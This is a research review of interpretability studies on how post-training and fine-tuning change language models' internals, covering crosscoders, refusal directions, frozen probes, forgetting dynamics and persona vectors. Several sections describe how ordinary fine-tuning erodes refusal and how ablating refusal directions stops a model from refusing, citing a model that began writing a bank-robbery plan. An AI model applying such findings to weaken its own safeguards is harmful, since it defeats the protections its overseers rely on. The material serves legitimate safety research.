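The original crosscoders seemed to find thousands of chat-only features, but many were artifacts of the training method. To keep most features inactive, training penalizes each feature by f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). This penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only in either of two ways.

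If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can push d_base to zero even though the concept is still there. The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. Suppose the concept has an activity of 1 and a vector of length 1 in each model. The penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 for a single shared feature and 1 + 1 = 2 for two separate features, so it does not favor the shared one.

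To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues found the multiple of each supposedly chat-only feature that best fitted the base model's states, then divided it by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the crosscoder classified 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed this test.

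BatchTopK fixes this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the most active features, about 100 per token on average. Splitting a concept across two features now uses two of these limited places, and no penalty pushes useful directions towards zero. With BatchTopK, most chat-only features passed the test. They included features for harmful requests, stereotypes, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

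Even the repaired crosscoder misses much of the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's version of every feature with the chat model's and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 78% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, over the first few tokens of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers. Swapping the part of the states that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over whole answers.

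### One more safety feature

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) used BatchTopK crosscoders to compare Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with a version trained further using SimPO, a preference method related to DPO. The SimPO version scores higher on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, though style explains part of its lead.

The direct comparison at layer 20 found no features unique to either version. Comparing each version separately with the base model then gave 113 features unique to the instruction-tuned version and 92 unique to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus sorted these features into categories. The paper reports that safety features rose by 32.8%, multilingual and other linguistic features by 43.8%, and features for following templates and instructions by 151.7%. Features for detecting hallucinations (made-up facts) fell by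 68.5%.

These figures are changes in each category's share of all the features counted, and the counts are small. The safety share rose from 16.07% to 21.35%, which fits 18 features out of 112 and 19 out of 89, so the 32.8% increase probably represents one additional feature. By the same arithmetic, the 151.7% rise means the number of features doubled, perhaps from one to two, and hallucination detection may have fallen from four features to one. The safety share grew mainly because other categories shrank, especially the one that includes code and mathematics, which went from about 32 features to 21.

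The rise in safety features also doesn't seem to be a general effect of preference training. When Boughorbel and colleagues examined a DPO-trained version of the same model, the safety share fell by 9.0%.

No unique features were found in the direct comparison, and this may be the more informative result. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that preference training after instruction tuning changes what the model tends to write without adding new internal concepts.

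### Existing features in new contexts

Galichin and colleagues propose that chat training in general mostly changes when existing features become active, which they call feature drift. They trained autoencoders only on base models' activations on web text, then tested them on the chat versions. They did this for six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each network's depth.

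Autoencoders trained on the base models still described the chat models well. Moving from web text to chat text raised the unexplained share of the variation in the states by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%, so most of the loss came from the change of text rather than fine-tuning. Autoencoders trained on the chat models did about 9% better. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

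Galichin and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the chat model's states are nearly the same as the base model's, by looking only at tokens where the cosine between the two states was below 0.9. These were between 13% and 17% of the total. Even there, the autoencoder's squared error was only 30% to 70% of the squared gap between the two models. However, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. For example, if each model has 100 active features and they share 50, the figure is 50 out of 150, or 33%.

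Refusal in Gemma 2 2B shows the same pattern. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the base model, then did the same for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. In causal tests, the chat model's features strongly affected whether it refused, while the base model's features had much less effect. Safety training therefore seems to have connected harmful requests to existing features that had been active in other contexts.

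Some of the difference between the lists may come from the prompt format, since the base model has no chat template and the team had to read its states at a different kind of token. The chat model's 64 features also explain only part of refusal. Their best combination had a cosine of 0.51 with the model's refusal direction, which accounts for about a quarter of that direction. The rest could involve many weaker existing features or something new.

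Feature drift is compatible with the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found. Suppose a base model has an apology feature that is active in letters from companies to dissatisfied customers, and fine-tuning makes it active on harmful requests too. For a given text, a crosscoder must give each feature the same activity in both models. On a harmful request, only the chat model's states contain the apology direction, so the crosscoder needs a separate chat-only feature for it. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such a case from a new concept.

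### Crossing early and late layers

Features from one layer don't show how the layers depend on each other. Fine-tuned late layers might work on any reasonable input, or only when the early layers have changed to match. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tests this by combining the early layers of one model with the late layers of another.

Take a base model B and a model D fine-tuned from it, and cut both at the same layer, about 60% of the way through the network. U is the state that the early layers produce, and L is the stack of late layers. Both models continue the same prompt, always choosing their most probable token, until they first disagree. Zhou then measures how strongly each combination of early and late layers favours D's token over B's:

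Y(U, L) = logit of D's token − logit of B's token.

This gives four cells: Y(U_B, L_B), Y(U_B, L_D), Y(U_D, L_B) and Y(U_D, L_D). The effect of switching to the fine-tuned late layers is

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B) on the base model's states, and

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) on the fine-tuned model's own states.

The interaction is C = Δ_D − Δ_B. If C is near zero, the late layers work equally well on either model's states. If C is positive, the late layers depend on the early layers they were trained with.

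Zhou applied the test to OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, and to five instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion weights.

| Models and prompts | Δ_B | Δ_D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, mathematics | 3.430 | 3.275 | −0.154 |
| Five instruction-tuned models, chat, formatting and safety | 0.759 | 2.439 | 1.680 |

On states from a model without the mathematics training, OpenMath2's late layers raised the fine-tuned model's token over the base model's by 3.43 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 31. They did about as well on OpenMath2's own states. In the instruction-tuned models, the late layers roughly doubled the odds on base states but multiplied them by about 11 on their own models' states. They ranked the instruction-tuned model's token first in 22.3% of cases on base states and 51.3% on their own models' states.

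The choice of where to cut the networks doesn't explain the result for instruction tuning, because the average interaction was positive at every cut Zhou tested, from 40% of the networks' depth (1.67) to the last layer alone (0.34). But the test covers only one token at a time, usually the first on which the two models disagree. The crossed models are also artificial and can behave like neither original, as Laubrock found when exchanging states between a base model and its SFT version.

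Zhou's wider comparison makes it doubtful that mathematics training changes late layers that work alone and that instruction tuning changes the whole network. The comparison uses seven models fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, with the same 1,400 prompts for each.

| Fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B | Interaction |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.46 |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 1.39 |
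| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 1.57 |
| Hermes 3 | 1.65 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 1.73 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 2.20 |

The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason from that stronger model's solutions, but it is much closer to the instruction-tuned models than to OpenMath2. The interaction also grew with each stage of Tülu 3's training, including the final stage on mathematics and checkable instructions. OpenMath2's value depends on the prompts. On this mixed set, its late layers worked somewhat better on the base model's states than on its own states.

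Zhou also trained the base model further on code and on biomedical text. Both versions became nearly 5% better at predicting text in their subject, but on the 1,400 prompts the interaction was only −0.002 for the code model and 0.018 for the biomedical model. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction was 0.283. Further training therefore doesn't always create dependence on the early layers, and a test can miss this dependence if its prompts don't match the training subject.

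### Same answers, different cues

Released models differ in too many ways to show what causes a large interaction, so Zhou ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama 3.1 8B. Zhou trained two copies of each model to give short answers in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed spelling. One copy was trained on prompts with the format request in ordinary words, and the other on prompts with an invented code for each format, such as "DAX". The questions, target answers, training method and number of training steps were identical. Both copies used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

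The table shows the interactions for three training runs of each kind, with each pair of runs in the same order.

| Base model | Ordinary instruction | Invented code | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8, 0.4, 1.6 | 3.9, 9.9, 5.7 | 5.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.5, −6.2, −3.8 | −2.5, −2.5, 2.9 | 4.18 |

The invented code raised the interaction in all six pairs. Zhou suggests that an ordinary instruction already produces states in the base model that the new late layers can use, whereas only the fine-tuned early layers can interpret "DAX". But the absolute values vary a lot, and two of the three Llama models trained on codes still had negative interactions. The result for Qwen also depends partly on the token used for comparison. Without a comparison token, the average difference falls to 2.15 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 5.05) for Qwen but stays at 4.13 for Llama.

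This experiment is the main reason not to read the earlier contrast as one between mathematics and instructions. The copies learned the same behaviour in the same way, yet their late layers depended on the early layers to different degrees. OpenMath2's small interaction on mathematics prompts may only mean that a base model already recognises mathematics problems. A model trained to solve the same problems in response to an invented code might depend heavily on its own early layers. Similarly, a refusal might need little change in the early layers if an obviously dangerous request triggers it, but a lot if the trigger is a random list of product codes. Zhou's safety prompts don't settle this because the reported averages combine them with ordinary conversation and formatting.

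### Refusal under three training methods

The training method also affects how a model computes a refusal, and not only in Llama 3.1 8B. Nguyen and colleagues applied their three methods to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B as well. They scored each attention head or MLP they tested by its effect on refusal, with positive scores for components that promote refusal and negative scores for those that work against it.

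| Base model | Plain SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One attention head stands out (−0.33) | One MLP dominates (+0.90) | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma 2 9B | Even, with all scores between +0.24 and +0.47 | Uneven, led by two MLPs (−0.44 and +0.25) | Even, with scores in the same range as plain SFT |
| Qwen3 8B | Mostly MLPs, which promote refusal | One MLP stands out (−0.36) | Mostly MLPs, with one at +0.48 |

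No method spread out the computation in every model. ORPO spread it out in Llama and Gemma but left one MLP with a fairly large effect in Qwen. Plain SFT made a single head most prominent in Llama but produced an even pattern in Gemma.

Training on reasoning produces a different kind of refusal, and this finding is more consistent across the models. In all three, the refusal directions under plain SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction under reasoning-based SFT. In both Qwen and Llama, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts grew gradually, without a sharp peak, only under reasoning-based SFT. In Gemma, ORPO departed from this pattern, with an unusually large separation in the late layers.

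Nguyen and colleagues interpret the gradual growth as a sign that reasoning distributes refusal through the network. But the component scores suggest that refusal is concentrated, since a single MLP dominates in Llama and two stand out in Gemma. Both results can be true, because many layers may help to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones while only a few components turn that separation into a refusal. The term "concentrated", like "thin", is therefore clear only when the measure is specified.

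An even pattern doesn't guarantee safe behaviour either. Gemma had similar component scores under plain SFT and ORPO, but it gave harmful answers to 31.0% of the StrongREJECT prompts after plain SFT and to none after ORPO.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of every layer exactly and kept the five strongest. Within those layers, they used a quick approximation to pick out attention heads, then measured only those heads and the MLPs exactly. The finding that component scores are even therefore applies only to the components that passed this selection. The ranking of components in Gemma was also unstable under plain SFT and ORPO when they resampled the prompts, which is partly to be expected when the scores are so similar.

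### Assigning layers to behaviours

Kinds of behaviour do differ when researchers compare positions in the text instead of layers. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) trained three models on 12 narrow behaviours with the same LoRA recipe, so that differences in training method wouldn't be mistaken for differences between behaviours, as often happens. While a model writes, its attention heads read keys and values, which are vectors stored for every earlier token. Loos and Eberle had the original model write answers using the fine-tuned model's stored vectors, and the fine-tuned model write answers using the original's.

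When given the fine-tuned model's vectors, the original model largely adopted conventions such as answering in German and, to a substantial degree, dispositions such as sycophancy. It generally didn't gain the ability to extract records as JSON or parse sentences, and it only partly learned to convert spelling into pronunciation. Conventions and dispositions therefore seem to depend mainly on how the fine-tuned model processes the earlier text, while capabilities seem to depend mainly on its weights as it writes. Much of the effect came from a few positions that were the same in every training example, such as template tokens. This fits Minder and colleagues' finding of a large share of chat-only features at template tokens.

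The split weakened with higher learning rates or when Loos and Eberle trained all the weights. It also covers only some of the behaviours relevant here. The models learned to refuse ordinary requests indiscriminately, which doesn't require recognising harm, and step-by-step reasoning counted as a convention, not a capability.

Nothing similar has emerged for layers. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found in *Representational Inertia* that the depth on which refusal depends ranges from about 31% to 88% of the network across six models. They also found that the order of behaviours by depth varies between models, and that this depth alone doesn't show where a behaviour is located.

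Late layers often have the largest measured effects, as they did for refusal under all three training methods. This is expected for almost any behaviour, because everything the early layers compute has to pass through the late ones to reach the output. A large effect in the late layers shows where the model expresses the behaviour, but the early layers may still do work that the late ones need. Researchers can sometimes tie a behaviour to particular layers in one model, with one training history and one set of prompts, but they can't assign a layer to safety, persona or capability training in general on the current evidence.

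## What a model represents and what its answers use

When fine-tuning changes a model's answers, it may have changed the model's representation of the prompt, which is the information its internal states carry, or only the readout, which is how the model turns that information into an answer. For example, a model that starts giving out bomb-making instructions may have stopped distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones, or it may distinguish them as well as before and answer anyway. Its refusal rate would be the same in both cases, so measuring it would not show which change had occurred.

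### What a probe can show

To measure representation separately from behaviour, researchers mostly use linear probes. A linear probe computes a score from an internal state h:

s = w · h + b.

The researchers choose w and b so that, for example, harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. They then test the probe on new requests and describe how far apart the two groups are with

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / standard deviation within the groups.

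If d′ is 0, the probe can't tell the groups apart. If it is negative, it puts them in the wrong order.

A model can have a high d′ for a property without using that property. Laubrock trained probes to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and they worked well in all six model families he tested. But a classifier using only word frequencies did as well or better. The models' states contained the information because the texts did, and the models mostly didn't use it in their own answers.

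A probe's failure is also inconclusive, since the information may sit at another token or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. To compare a model before and after fine-tuning, researchers can train a new probe on the fine-tuned model, which tests whether the information is still there, or reuse the old ("frozen") probe, which tests whether it is still there in the same form.

### Four properties before and after post-training

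*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their post-trained versions on knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence. It mainly uses Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each in a base, an SFT and a final instruction-tuned version, and adds a few other models for refusal and confidence.

For knowledge, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on both, copied one internal state at a time from the true statement's run into the false one's, and recorded how far this moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". This produced a map of the layers and tokens where the fact affects the answer. In the Llama models, the maps before and after post-training had correlations of about 0.98 or more on every dataset. These correlations slightly overstate the similarity, because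 the method sets the weaker half of each map's range to zero, and two maps made up mostly of zeros will match in most places. Individual cells still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

States copied from the base model into the post-trained model nearly always worked, but states copied in the other direction often failed. Post-training apparently kept the old representations usable and added new ones that the base model couldn't use.

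The representation of truthfulness changed least. Du and colleagues found a truthfulness direction by comparing a model's average internal states for true and false statements. On six datasets, a probe built from the base Llama model and one built from the instruction-tuned model classified the tuned model's states with accuracies less than four percentage points apart. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model's states also flipped its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as adding the tuned model's own direction did.

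Refusal was different. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B opened its answers with a refusal when the team removed a refusal direction from its states on harmful requests or added one on harmless requests.

| Version and request | No change | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, harmful, direction removed | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Instruction-tuned, harmful, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 95% |
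| SFT, harmless, direction added | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruction-tuned, harmless, direction added | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, which seems right for that model. But the same direction made the SFT version refuse 85% of harmless requests, so the change may depend partly on the type of post-training. The base model's direction may also have more to do with the subject of the requests than with refusal. It is the difference between the model's states for harmful and harmless requests, and the model refused only 21% of the harmful ones.

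To study confidence, the team looked at "entropy neurons", units in the last layer that make the output probabilities more or less even without changing which token is most likely. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so they can't explain why post-trained models differ in confidence from base models, and the cause is still unknown.

### Harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning

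The doubt about the refusal direction comes from failing to distinguish between recognising that a request is harmful and being about to refuse it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, separated the two by reading the same models at two different tokens.

Fine-tuning on harmless data is known to sometimes weaken a chat model's refusals. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after 200 training steps on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, it began writing a numbered plan. It still refused after the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of math problems.

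The team fine-tuned eight chat models on innocent datasets, producing 138 fine-tuned versions. Of these, 105 came from using LoRA to train seven models, with between 8 and 32 billion weights, three times on each of five datasets. Another 15 came from a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and 18 came from training all the weights of two models on three of the datasets. A language model judged the versions' answers to 288 harmful requests, and a second judge checked the labels. The team counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. This happened in 84 of the 138 versions.

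Whether refusal weakened depended heavily on the dataset. Among the 105 models, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its runs, Dolly (another set of general instructions) in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, never weakened it. GSM8K weakened it only in OLMo 2 13B, where refusal fell by 23 to 35 points in all three runs.

The team trained a harmfulness probe at every layer of each original chat model and then froze it. They read the states at the last token of the request, when the model has processed the whole request, and at the last token of the chat template (a line break in Llama 3.1), just before the model produces the first word of its answer. The main measure, retention, is the probe's d′ in the fine-tuned model divided by its d′ in the original, taking the median over layers in the second half of the network.

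At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, median retention was 0.87 where refusal had held and 0.38 where it had weakened.

| Chat model | Complied before fine-tuning | Complied after, where refusal weakened | Template retention, refusal weakened | Template retention, refusal held |
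|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.27–0.34 | 0.89–1.02 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 0.44–0.53 | 0.62–0.89 |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 0.44–0.49 | 0.69–0.96 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% | 0.33–0.37 | 0.42–0.94 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% | 0.20–0.45 | 0.46–0.93 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% | 0.35–0.49 | 0.51–0.85 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.57–0.76 | 0.88–0.99 |
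| Qwen3 30B, mixture of experts | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 0.41–0.50 | 0.78–0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights trained | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% | 0.23–0.26 | none held |
| Qwen3 8B, all weights trained | 3.1% | 40.6–70.8% | 0.32–0.41 | none held |

Within each model, every version with weakened refusal retained less than every version whose refusal had not weakened. The numbers aren't comparable across models. Qwen3 32B retained at least 0.57 even where refusal weakened, while some versions of Gemma 3 12B fell below 0.5 even though their compliance rose by less than 10 points.

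With a retention of 0.38, the model still keeps most of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 10, with a standard deviation of 1, so that d′ is 10. Where refusal weakened, the gap between the averages typically shrank to 0.53 times its original size and the spread grew by a factor of 1.3. In the example, harmful requests now average 5.3 with a standard deviation of 1.3, and d′ is about 4.1. Almost every harmful request still scores above almost every harmless one, but a threshold set at 5, halfway between the original averages, now misses about 40% of the harmful requests. The real probes missed a median of 39% at the template's last token, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request, and never flagged a harmless request.

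### Is the change at the template about harm?

Fine-tuning trains a model on answers, and each answer starts at the template's last token, so fine-tuning on any data is likely to cause some change there. To see how much, Cao and colleagues trained another probe to detect whether a request was longer than the median for its group, a property unrelated to harm. This probe also kept its separation at the end of the request, with a median retention of 0.99. At the template, median retention fell to 0.72 where refusal had held and 0.58 where it had weakened.

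So part of the loss is general, but the harmfulness probe tracked refusal much more closely than the length probe did. It ranked the versions with weakened refusal below the others in all eight chat models, while the length probe did so in only two.

The same link appears in individual requests. The scale here sets the original model's average for harmless requests at 0 and its average for harmful requests at 1. At the template, the harmful requests that a fine-tuned model answered had a median score of 0.39, while those it still refused had a median of 0.62. At the end of the request, the answered ones still had a median of 0.95. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score for a request for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 at the template, and the model answered it. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still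 declined, giving a warning instead of its usual refusal.

Cao and colleagues do not claim that the shift at the template causes the compliance. A model that has become more inclined to comply has to differ somewhere just before it starts to answer, and the probe may only be detecting the answer the model is about to give. In the runs they followed during training, the template separation had dropped to about half after 25 steps, when compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This timing is consistent with the shift causing the compliance, but there is another possible explanation. The models always chose their most probable token, so the probability of a refusal could fall a long way before the first word changed.

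Training a new probe on each fine-tuned model raised the retention of the separation at the template from 0.38 to 0.67. Part of the drop therefore comes from a change in how the states encode the information, and the rest is a loss that a new linear probe doesn't recover.

The result for the request itself is less certain because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, and a probe can partly learn to recognise the collection. On requests from other sources, the probe was weaker even in the original models. Where refusal had weakened, its median retention on these requests fell to 0.84 at the end of the request, compared with 0.46 at the template. The gap between the two positions remains, but "intact" is too strong a word for requests unlike those the probe was trained on.

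XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them, is an even harder test. Across all models, retention at the template was 0.80 where refusal had weakened and 0.96 where it had held. But among the LoRA-trained versions of Qwen3 8B and 32B, retention was slightly higher in those with weakened refusal. In these models, the change at the template may affect obviously harmful requests more than requests that need a careful reading.

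With those limits, ordinary fine-tuning seems to leave a model able to recognise a harmful request but change how it responds. This agrees with the earlier finding that safety training is shallow, acting mainly on the first tokens of an answer. It would also help explain how training on a single refusal could restore lost safety, though nobody has tested whether that repair works because the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

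### Readouts that got worse and readouts that got better

In the harmfulness study, the two positions are only a few tokens apart, and the second comes immediately before the answer. Laubrock's experiments are the best reason not to conclude from this that readout happens in the last layers.

He first asked the models whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts, which were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. He compared the probabilities of the two possible answers to measure how strongly each model favored one, even if it always gave the same answer. For the textbook summaries, the probes' median d′ was 3.70, while the d′ for the base models' answers ranged from −0.12 to 1.64.

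Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, with an average change in d′ of −0.34. Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries. Some models' preferences ended up reversed, with human texts looking more AI-like than AI texts. A general bias towards answering "human" can't cause this reversal, because it moves every text by the same amount. These are differences in preference, though, and many models gave nearly every text the same answer before and after post-training.

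To find the weights responsible, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another, much as in the four-cell test. The base version of Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model, had a d′ of 0.43 on the textbook summaries, and SFT reduced it to −0.04. A hybrid of the base model's first 8 layers and the fine-tuned model's other 24 had a d′ of 0.59, while a hybrid of the fine-tuned model's first 8 and the base model's other 24 had a d′ of −0.50. The early layers determined the result in both cases. In OLMo 2 7B, the first 6 fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the full decline.

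The experiment shows that the early weights are enough to transfer the difference, but it doesn't show that the early layers compute it, because such hybrids can behave like neither parent.

Early weights can change a readout because every layer also processes the tokens of the question. Laubrock exchanged internal states and showed that, by layer 16, the effect came entirely from the positions after the text. Fine-tuning had changed how these later tokens take up information from the text, which begins well before the last layers. But in the lower half of Apertus, the text's own states also carried part of the difference, so even here the representation didn't stay entirely fixed.

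In his second test, he asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, but the models' answers often failed to do so.

| Model | Base model's answers (d′) | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
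| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

The maximum possible value was 4.54. Post-training corrected the answers of the two models that had handled the negation badly, left Qwen3's perfect answers unchanged and made OLMo 3's slightly worse. The correction came from the middle layers, roughly 9 to 16 of 32.

A probe trained on statements without negation suggests what had gone wrong. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it scored false negated statements above true ones, apparently because it had learned to detect whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly. This qualifies Du and colleagues' result for truthfulness, since their main transfer test contained no negated statements. A truthfulness direction can stay much the same for simple facts even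 if the effect of negation on it changes.

OLMo 2 is also the clearest case of post-training changing more than readout. Laubrock copied only the fine-tuned model's states at the statement's tokens into the base model at layer 12, and this produced 82% of the repair. The base model's upper layers could use these states, so the base model's own representation of the statement had lacked something they needed. The effect remained when the statement came before the question, so the fine-tuned model wasn't just representing the statement differently because it had already processed the question. In Apertus, the same exchange never produced more than 23% of the repair.

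### What decides the direction

The training data may explain why the same post-training harms one judgment and repairs another. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This suggests that training improves a readout when the data contain valid examples of it and may distort it otherwise.

He then tested this directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 authorship judgments of news articles. With correct labels, d′ on new articles from the same source rose to 4.28, compared with 0.13 when the labels were random. It also rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chat messages.

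The fine-tuned model's internal states still separated human from AI chat messages about as well as before, with a probe d′ of 1.32 compared with 1.42. The model was applying what it had learned about news to chat messages, where the same cues indicated the opposite label. Its answers to individual chat messages followed the scores of a news probe taken from the base model, with a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.04 with random labels.

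Training on a couple of thousand examples can therefore set the direction of a readout with little change to how the model represents the text. The experiment doesn't explain the original decline, since training on the ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce it.

### Fast suppression, slow drift

All these comparisons use models after a fixed amount of training. If readout changes faster than representation, the difference might disappear with more steps. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, tracked both readout and representation over very long training runs, using an artificial grammar in which they knew exactly what there was to represent.

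In this grammar, a starting symbol expands into two symbols, each of these into two more, and so on for four levels, which gives a sequence of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions. The team pretrained a small model on the whole grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six. The fine-tuning data omitted the other three but did not penalise them.

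The model soon stopped producing the missing expansions, whose share fell from one half to nearly zero. But when the team put them into a prompt, the model's internal states still represented them as equivalent to the ones it still produced, and it predicted the continuation almost as well as possible. This ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues explain the gap with the learning rate η. Their training algorithm moves each weight by roughly η at every step. If the steps all go the same way, the weight travels a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they are random, they partly cancel, and the distance is only about η√t. To cover a distance D, the two cases need

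t ≈ D/η for steady movement, and t ≈ D²/η² for random movement.

Tripling the learning rate should therefore make a steady change 3 times as fast and a random one 9 times as fast. Across three learning rates, suppression sped up like a steady change and the loss of representations like a random one. So the data train the model to stop using the missing expansions, but their representations are gradually lost only because noise from successive training batches keeps moving the weights.

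Two further tests support this. When the team changed the training objective so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely, the representations decayed just as before. When they also tested pulling the weights towards their pretrained values, suppression was just as fast, but a strong enough pull preserved the representations throughout the run.

A similar sequence appeared in a model with 34 million weights, pretrained on mixed English and French and then fine-tuned on English only. It stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, and its representations of French sentences began to deteriorate only after that. The result was the same with English and Turkish. In two real coding models, both versions of Qwen2.5-Coder fine-tuned to use one formatting style, this separation appeared only in some cases, so it is unclear how well the account applies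 to large models.

If it does, the harmfulness result may depend on the length of training. Cao and colleagues trained on data without harmful requests, so those requests were in the same position as French or the missing expansions. Their separation survived 200 steps of training, but noise might still weaken it over a much longer run. How long that would take in a model with billions of weights is unknown.

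### Is the split special to safety?

The split does not seem to be specific to safety, since it also appears for authorship, negation, French and synonyms in an invented grammar. Even the length of a request stayed readable at the end of the request and became less so at the template. Refusal does stand out in how closely the change just before the answer followed the change in behaviour. It is also unusually easy to study in this way, because it depends largely on one judgment about the prompt, which researchers can probe for at one token.

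A more useful distinction may be whether a model's answers fall short of what it represents. Laubrock also tested plain statements about a wide range of facts, where the difficulty is knowing the fact at all. The base version of OLMo 2 had a d′ of 1.79 in its answers and 2.15 in its probe, so a better readout had little unused information to draw on. Post-training raised the answers only to 1.84. The gain was much larger for negation, where the model already represented all the information it needed.

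On this view, safety training is easy where pretraining has already taught the model to recognise harm, and it is easy to undo for the same reason. If a request is dangerous for a reason the model doesn't understand, changing the readout wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help the model state a fact it never learned.

It is harder to tell whether mathematical training mainly changes readout. A solution depends on many intermediate results that don't exist until the model writes them, so a probe at the end of the question may find nothing. The experiments with stored keys and values support this, since capabilities there depended mainly on the fine-tuned weights while the model was writing. A fair comparison would be to apply the same frozen probes for intermediate quantities, such as a subtotal or the next operation, throughout a solution before and after training. If the probes kept working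 while accuracy rose, mathematical training would also be largely a change in readout, spread over hundreds of tokens instead of concentrated at one.

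## Where persona training acts

A character shows throughout an answer, in both what the model recommends and how it talks, whereas researchers can look for a refusal at a single token. To find a character inside a model, they therefore average the model's internal states over whole answers, then compare answers that show the character with answers that don't.

### Persona vectors

This comparison gives a persona vector, a direction in the residual stream along which a trait such as malice or sycophancy varies. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. They give a model instructions that call for the trait, then instructions that call for its opposite, and have it answer the same questions under both. Another model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail on either count. At a given layer, the persona vector is

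v = (average state over answers with the trait) − (average state over answers with the opposite).

To steer a model with this vector, Moskvoretskii and colleagues use the formula

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖,

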